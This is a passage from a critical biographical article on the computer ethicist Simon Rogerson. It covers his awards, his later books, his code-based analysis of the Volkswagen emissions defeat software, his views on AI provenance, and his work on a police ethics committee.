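| Award | Research Informed Teaching Award, De Montfort University, shared with Tugrul Essendal | 2007 | Teaching of professionalism in computing |
| Fellowship | IMIS | 1995 | Senior professional standing |
| Fellowship | Royal Society of Arts | 1996 | Support for the society's aims and a record of achievement |
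| Fellowship | BCS | 2004 | Senior professional standing |
| Certificate | IEEE Certificate of Appreciation | 1998 | Work on the Software Engineering Code |
| Certificate | BCS Honorary Certificate in Data Protection | 2003 | Developing a data protection qualification |
| Service award | De Montfort University | 2009 | Twenty-five years' employment, 1983–2008 |
| Service award | ACM Recognition of Service Award | 2018 | Contributions to the 2018 ACM code |
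| Finalist | World Technology Award for Ethics | 2003 | A place among the finalists |

The first two matter most, because international bodies in his own field chose him for his work as a whole. 3BL Media describes the ACM award as annual, and Gotterbarn had won it in 2002. The Namur Award goes to one person roughly every two years. *11th IFIP-WG9.2 NAMUR AWARD Call for Nominations* (Goujon, 2010) lists the winners, starting with Joseph Weizenbaum in 1991, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later became a critic of his field. Rogerson was the fifth. The committee wrote that by choosing him it wanted to stress the need to put ethics on the agenda of ICT research and practice.

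Both juries had connections to Rogerson. Jacques Berleur, who chaired the Namur committee by 2010, had spoken at the first ETHICOMP. The field was so small that it would have been hard to assemble a jury that knew Rogerson's work but didn't know him personally.

Rogerson dates the Namur Award to 1999, and Goujon dates it to 2000. Rogerson's list of talks places his acceptance address for "the 1999" award in Belgium in January 2000. The committee later followed the same timetable. Scoop's *International recognition for Waikato Professor*, a 2003 press release, announced Ian Witten as winner of the 2004 award, with the ceremony to follow in January 2004. Rogerson therefore probably heard the news in 1999 and collected the award in January 2000. The better date is 2000, which the award committee uses.

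### Craftspeople and reformers

Rogerson also appears among the 24 admired computing professionals whom Chuck Huff, a psychologist at St. Olaf College in Minnesota, studied with Rogerson's help. Their paper for ETHICOMP 2005, *Craft and Reform in Moral Exemplars in Computing*, describes the method. In November 2002 seven experts in computer ethics agreed to look for a sustained commitment to moral ideals or evidence of virtue in computing work, decisions that matched those ideals, a willingness to risk self-interest, and a tendency to inspire colleagues. They considered 63 nominees from Britain, Scandinavia and the Netherlands, and removed anyone whom even one expert doubted. The researchers contacted 35 people and interviewed 24, a response rate of 69%, although the paper gives 71.43% and Huff's later slides give 74%.

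Each interview lasted about three hours, and the subject told between 19 and 30 stories from working life. The researchers rated the stories for themes and combined the ratings into two scores. People with a high craft score worked on behalf of users and customers, saw obstacles as puzzles and built their values into the systems they designed. One of Huff's examples is Alan Newell, who developed systems for disabled people. People with a high reform score thought the social system itself had to change. They saw individuals as victims of injustice and obstacles as active opposition, and they tended to be gloomier about what they had achieved. Huff's examples are Frances Grundy, who worked to bring women into computing, and Ove Ivarsen, who developed a user award for the Swedish trade union confederation LO.

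The two scores are on separate scales, so a person can score high or low on both. Huff and Rogerson found that many exemplars were mixtures. In *Good Computing*, Huff and Barnard (2010) likewise conclude that there are at least two ways of putting moral concerns at the centre of a computing career, and almost certainly more.

One biographical account, citing a 2009 article by Huff and Barnard, calls Rogerson a reformer in his academic career. The label fits his work on codes and research guidelines, through which he tried to change how a whole profession behaves. It fits SoDIS less well, since that is a tool for designers who want to do right by the people their system affects. In his cheerful interview with ACM Computers & Society, he also doesn't sound like a man who feels surrounded by opponents. Huff's 2008 slides place him on a chart of both scores but do not use him as an example of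 either type. His position on that chart is better evidence than the single word, and he may be better described as a mixture, leaning towards reform.

Rogerson's inclusion among the exemplars was not an independent honour, because he sat on the panel that chose them and collaborated on the research. It is unclear whether he took part in the decision on his own name. The claim that he was Europe's first professor of computer ethics was already doubtful, and Huff broadens it by introducing him as the "first Professor of Computer Ethics".

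## Work as professor emeritus since 2010

De Montfort's publication DMYou reported Rogerson's departure under the headline "Computer Ethics Pioneer Retires". In his CV, Rogerson describes the emeritus title as a "lifetime appointment" at CCSR, though "lifetime" probably adds little, because most emeritus titles have no end date. Such titles generally bring no salary or duties, but they let retired professors keep using the university's name when they publish or give advice.

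His lists of teaching areas and administrative duties end in 2010, when he gave up his modules on computer ethics, professionalism and research ethics and his seats on faculty committees. He continued to supervise his remaining doctoral students, and between 2011 and 2020 he examined nine candidates for other universities, eight in England and Wales and one at Uppsala in Sweden. He also refereed applications for the European Research Council in 2019 and 2021.

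In 2012 he became an honorary adviser to iEthics, a computer ethics society in Hong Kong, and from 2018 to 2021 he sat on the ethics board of SAFECARE, a European project on protecting health infrastructure. When he handed over JICES at the end of 2021, he became its editor emeritus. Such work leaves few public records, so his CV is the main evidence for most of it.

In 2011 Rogerson and four co-authors published DIODE, a procedure for assessing the ethics of new and emerging technologies, in JICES, which he was then editing. Academics, government staff and commercial practitioners designed it together, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work. In 1995 he and Bynum had wanted somebody to examine each technical advance before anyone applied it, and DIODE was an attempt to set out how to do this.

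### The archive and the three books

Short announced in September 2021 that the university's archive had accepted Rogerson's papers, which anyone can see by appointment. The press cuttings that The National Archives lists may be the most useful part for checking his career, because other people wrote them at the time.

Short writes that Rogerson greatly enjoyed the sorting and that it inspired three books, one of which had just come out. This is plausible for the first two, since both reuse his older writing. In *Technology Ethics*, Rogerson (2023) presents all three as the product of research going back to 1995 and doesn't mention the archive. He calls the trilogy "a world first" but doesn't explain in what sense.

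*The Evolving Landscape of Ethical Digital Technology* (2021) is an anthology of papers from 1995 to 2020 and the most academic of the three books. Rogerson groups the papers under five themes: the journey of technology, the process of building it, its products, education and the future. The section on products is the longest, at 91 pages, with papers on smart cards, patient records, internet voting and older people left behind by the move online during the Covid-19 pandemic. The three papers on the future date from 1998, 2004 and 2015, so readers can compare what he expected with what happened. Younger academics contribute to the conclusion.

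Rogerson wrote *Ethical Digital Technology in Practice* (2022) for people who build and manage systems. In it he tried to turn his articles from trade magazines, professional journals and blogs into a blueprint for good practice. He set out some of its themes in *Reimagining ethical digital technology*, a Computer Weekly article for the launch. He complains that rules easily become "instruments of blatant superficial compliance" and that a compliance culture stops people from discussing difficult cases. He also thinks that laws come too late. The Online Safety Bill, then before the British parliament, could not help people who had already suffered or died because of what happened to them online. He wants developers to study social effects while they build, so that lawmakers get an early warning.

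His advice to organisations is much vaguer. He lists eleven "spheres" in which they need a presence, including finance, research, partnerships, politics and the virtual world, and asks them to consider ethical and social perspectives throughout. Almost any large organisation could adopt this list without changing much. The Post Office, one of Rogerson's examples, was active in most of these spheres while prosecuting sub-postmasters on the evidence of Horizon, its faulty accounting system. (He writes that many of the 736 convictions were overturned in 2020, but courts had overturned only six by the end of that year.) SoDIS gives a developer more specific guidance, because its questions are about a particular task and a particular person.

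*Imagine! Ethical Digital Technology for Everyone* (2023) uses stories, pictures and poems, and is meant for readers of any age. It reprints a 2020 paper in which Rogerson argued for using poems to teach about the social impact of technology. In 2017 he had also written *The data shadow*, a hypothetical story about somebody's personal data on the internet, based on real events. A story can't show how common a harm is, but it can show readers with no technical knowledge how a design decision affects a person, which they would be unlikely to learn from a SoDIS analysis. An exhibition on the same theme opened at the British Science Festival and was in Buxton until the end of March 2023, with plans to take it around Spanish universities.

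The publisher's page for the trilogy has endorsements rather than reviews. One is by Huff, who had studied Rogerson as a moral exemplar and written with him. Another is by Declan Brady, president of the Irish Computer Society, who recommends the second book as a practical resource. Veronica Ashby's notice in the Buxton Advertiser is the closest to an outside opinion on the page. In it she calls the exhibition outstanding but doesn't discuss the books.

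### Volkswagen's emissions software

In March 2018 Rogerson applied the Software Engineering Code, clause by clause, to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which had broken in September 2015. In 2006 Volkswagen engineers designing a diesel engine for the United States could not meet the stricter limits due the following year, so they wrote software that recognised when a car was undergoing a laboratory test. The car kept its nitrogen oxide emissions within the limit during the test but gave off far more on the road. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay a $2.8 billion penalty over some 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States.

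Rogerson finds breaches of eight clauses of the code:

| Clause | Duty | Rogerson's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | Approve software only if it is safe and serves the public good | The extra pollution damages health and the environment |
| 1.04 | Disclose dangers to the people or authorities concerned | There is no evidence that any software engineer did |
| 1.06 | Avoid deception in statements about software | Volkswagen praised the software in public while many inside knew the truth, probably including the engineers |
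| 2.07 | Report matters of social concern to the employer or client | Some people raised concerns but let managers steer them towards deception |
| 3.03 | Identify and address legal and environmental issues | The regulations were explicit, though it is unclear whether the engineers knew they were breaking them |
| 6.06 | Obey the law, except where the public interest forbids it | The company put its prosperity first |
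| 6.07 | Describe software accurately | The software did what its designers intended, which was to deceive regulators and the public |
| 6.13 | Report serious breaches to the authorities when internal discussion is hopeless | Nobody did, although the company's culture left little point in complaining to managers |

He classes Volkswagen's software as safety-critical, meaning that its failure can kill or injure, because nitrogen oxides help to form ozone and fine particles. But the software caused harm by working exactly as its designers intended, not by failing, so better project management would have made the deception more efficient without preventing it.

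Rogerson spreads the responsibility widely. A senior manager authorised the project knowing that the cars could not pass the tests without the software. Those involved were told not to get caught and to destroy documents. Rogerson also blames Volkswagen's code of conduct, which emphasised secrecy and promoting the company's interests, because he argues that it encouraged dishonesty and protected it from disclosure. He does not think any of this excuses the engineers, and writes that ignorance "cannot and must not be a form of defence".

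The case against individual engineers is weaker than that sentence suggests. Rogerson first says they were "likely" to have known of the cover-up, then concludes that the professionals "must have been party" to it. He also thinks a large team probably built the software. One member of such a team might have written only the routine that recognises a laboratory test, which has innocent uses, such as switching off traction control while two wheels stand still. Whether that engineer did wrong depends on what he or she knew or could easily have found out, but the engineers who understood the whole design have no such excuse.

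Rogerson helped to write the code, and he applies it to anyone who plans or writes software, whatever their job title and apparently whether or not they belong to a body that has adopted it. That is reasonable if the code only records what society already expects of engineers. But the code still would not have protected a Volkswagen engineer. Two of the commentators he cites attribute the lack of whistleblowers to the personal consequences of speaking out, and a clause that requires people to report their employer doesn't make those consequences less severe.

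Rogerson accepts part of this objection. In a 2017 editorial in JICES he had called it "folly" to think that codes alone could stop unethical practice, and in the Volkswagen article he says that education won't be enough without "adequate social supports". He wants engineers to resist temptation and companies to have less opportunity to cheat, but most of his detail is about education, such as his suggestion that students compare Volkswagen's code of conduct with the engineers' code. Regulators could probably have done more to reduce the opportunity to cheat by testing cars on the road as well as in the laboratory, which would have exposed the software no matter how obedient the engineers were.

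### Provenance and artificial intelligence

Rogerson writes about artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as the latest in a long line of technologies that companies and politicians adopt before thinking about the effects. *DMU expert on the five big issues facing digital technology*, a De Montfort University comment piece of 16 May 2023, covers AI alongside careless advertising, poor access in the countryside, drones and the Horizon scandal. In it, he calls AI the latest "technological bandwagon" and says that suppliers and politicians promote it as the first choice for all sorts of problems. He welcomed the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published that March. The letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Rogerson describes the request more broadly, as a six-month pause in AI development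 while people agreed on safety rules. He concluded that the bandwagon "has been challenged!", but no leading laboratory paused.

He was more specific the same year in an article for BCS, where he supported a call by the writer Nina Schick for visible authentication of content from generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Rogerson recalled that in 2005 he had called for search engines to show the provenance of information, meaning where it came from and where and how somebody had altered it, so that readers could decide how much to trust it before acting on it. "It never happened!" he wrote. He now saw the same need in generative AI.

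Rogerson's audit trail is harder to apply to generative AI than to search. A search engine leads to a page that somebody wrote, and that page could in principle carry its whole history. A language model composes an answer from patterns in a huge number of documents, so a sentence often has no single origin to record. The sentence can still be labelled as machine-generated, perhaps with the name of the machine. Provenance also doesn't establish truth, since a photograph with a perfect record may have a false caption and a machine's answer may be correct. The audit trail would work best for pictures and documents that start with a known author and are then passed on by many people. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of generative AI to mark its output as artificial in a machine-readable form, but it doesn't require the history of alterations that Rogerson wanted.

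Rogerson returned to the older theme in a webinar on 26 September 2024. FS Club's announcement, *Ethical Digital Technology* (2024), describes the adoption of AI as typical of development driven by commercial and political pressures with little regard for society as a whole.

His January 2025 article first appeared in The Conversation, where academics write for the public, and Stuff republished it as *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, Rogerson looks to Ada Lovelace, Alan Turing, George Orwell, Norbert Wiener and Stephen Hawking for guidance. Lovelace thought that people first overrate a new invention and later underrate it. Wiener, whom Rogerson calls the founder of computer ethics, warned in 1950 that a machine able to learn would be under no obligation to make decisions that people could accept.

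The treatment of Orwell is less convincing. Rogerson takes a passage about machines from *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937) and substitutes "AI" for the machines. He is open about this, but it shows only that Orwell's complaint was general enough to fit almost any technology. Rogerson also writes that AI models are "still not really thinking" because they build sentences from probabilities. That describes how a model produces an answer but doesn't settle how good the answer can be. He ends by supposing that his five thinkers would have seen fools rushing in, but doesn't say what anyone should do about it.

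### The West Midlands Police ethics committee

Rogerson joined this committee in 2022, where he has been able to examine such systems before they come into use. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, set it up with the police to advise on projects from the force's Data Analytics Lab. Members of the original committee formally applied and were interviewed, and Rogerson presumably was too. His fellow members include lawyers, a criminologist, an economist and a doctor.

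*Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, a research project that included 26 interviews, reports that the committee has met at least quarterly since 2019 and publishes its papers and minutes. The committee reviews some tools when they are still ideas and others when they are ready for use. Its cases have included a chatbot for 101, the non-emergency police number, and an algorithm for identifying high-risk stalkers or their victims. Cases like the stalking algorithm make the work difficult because a victim may die if the algorithm misses a dangerous man, but if it flags too many people, the police will treat harmless people as threats and have less time for dangerous ones.

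This is closer to the ethical audit Rogerson proposed in 1995 than any of his consultancy jobs was. The committee has recommended independent audits, but it can only advise, and the chief constable may go ahead regardless. Because the minutes are published, other people can at least see when that happens.

The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's minutes, *Ethics Committee* (2024), list Rogerson as present at a three-hour online meeting on 4 September 2024. He was still a member on 5 March 2025, when he sent his apologies (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2025).
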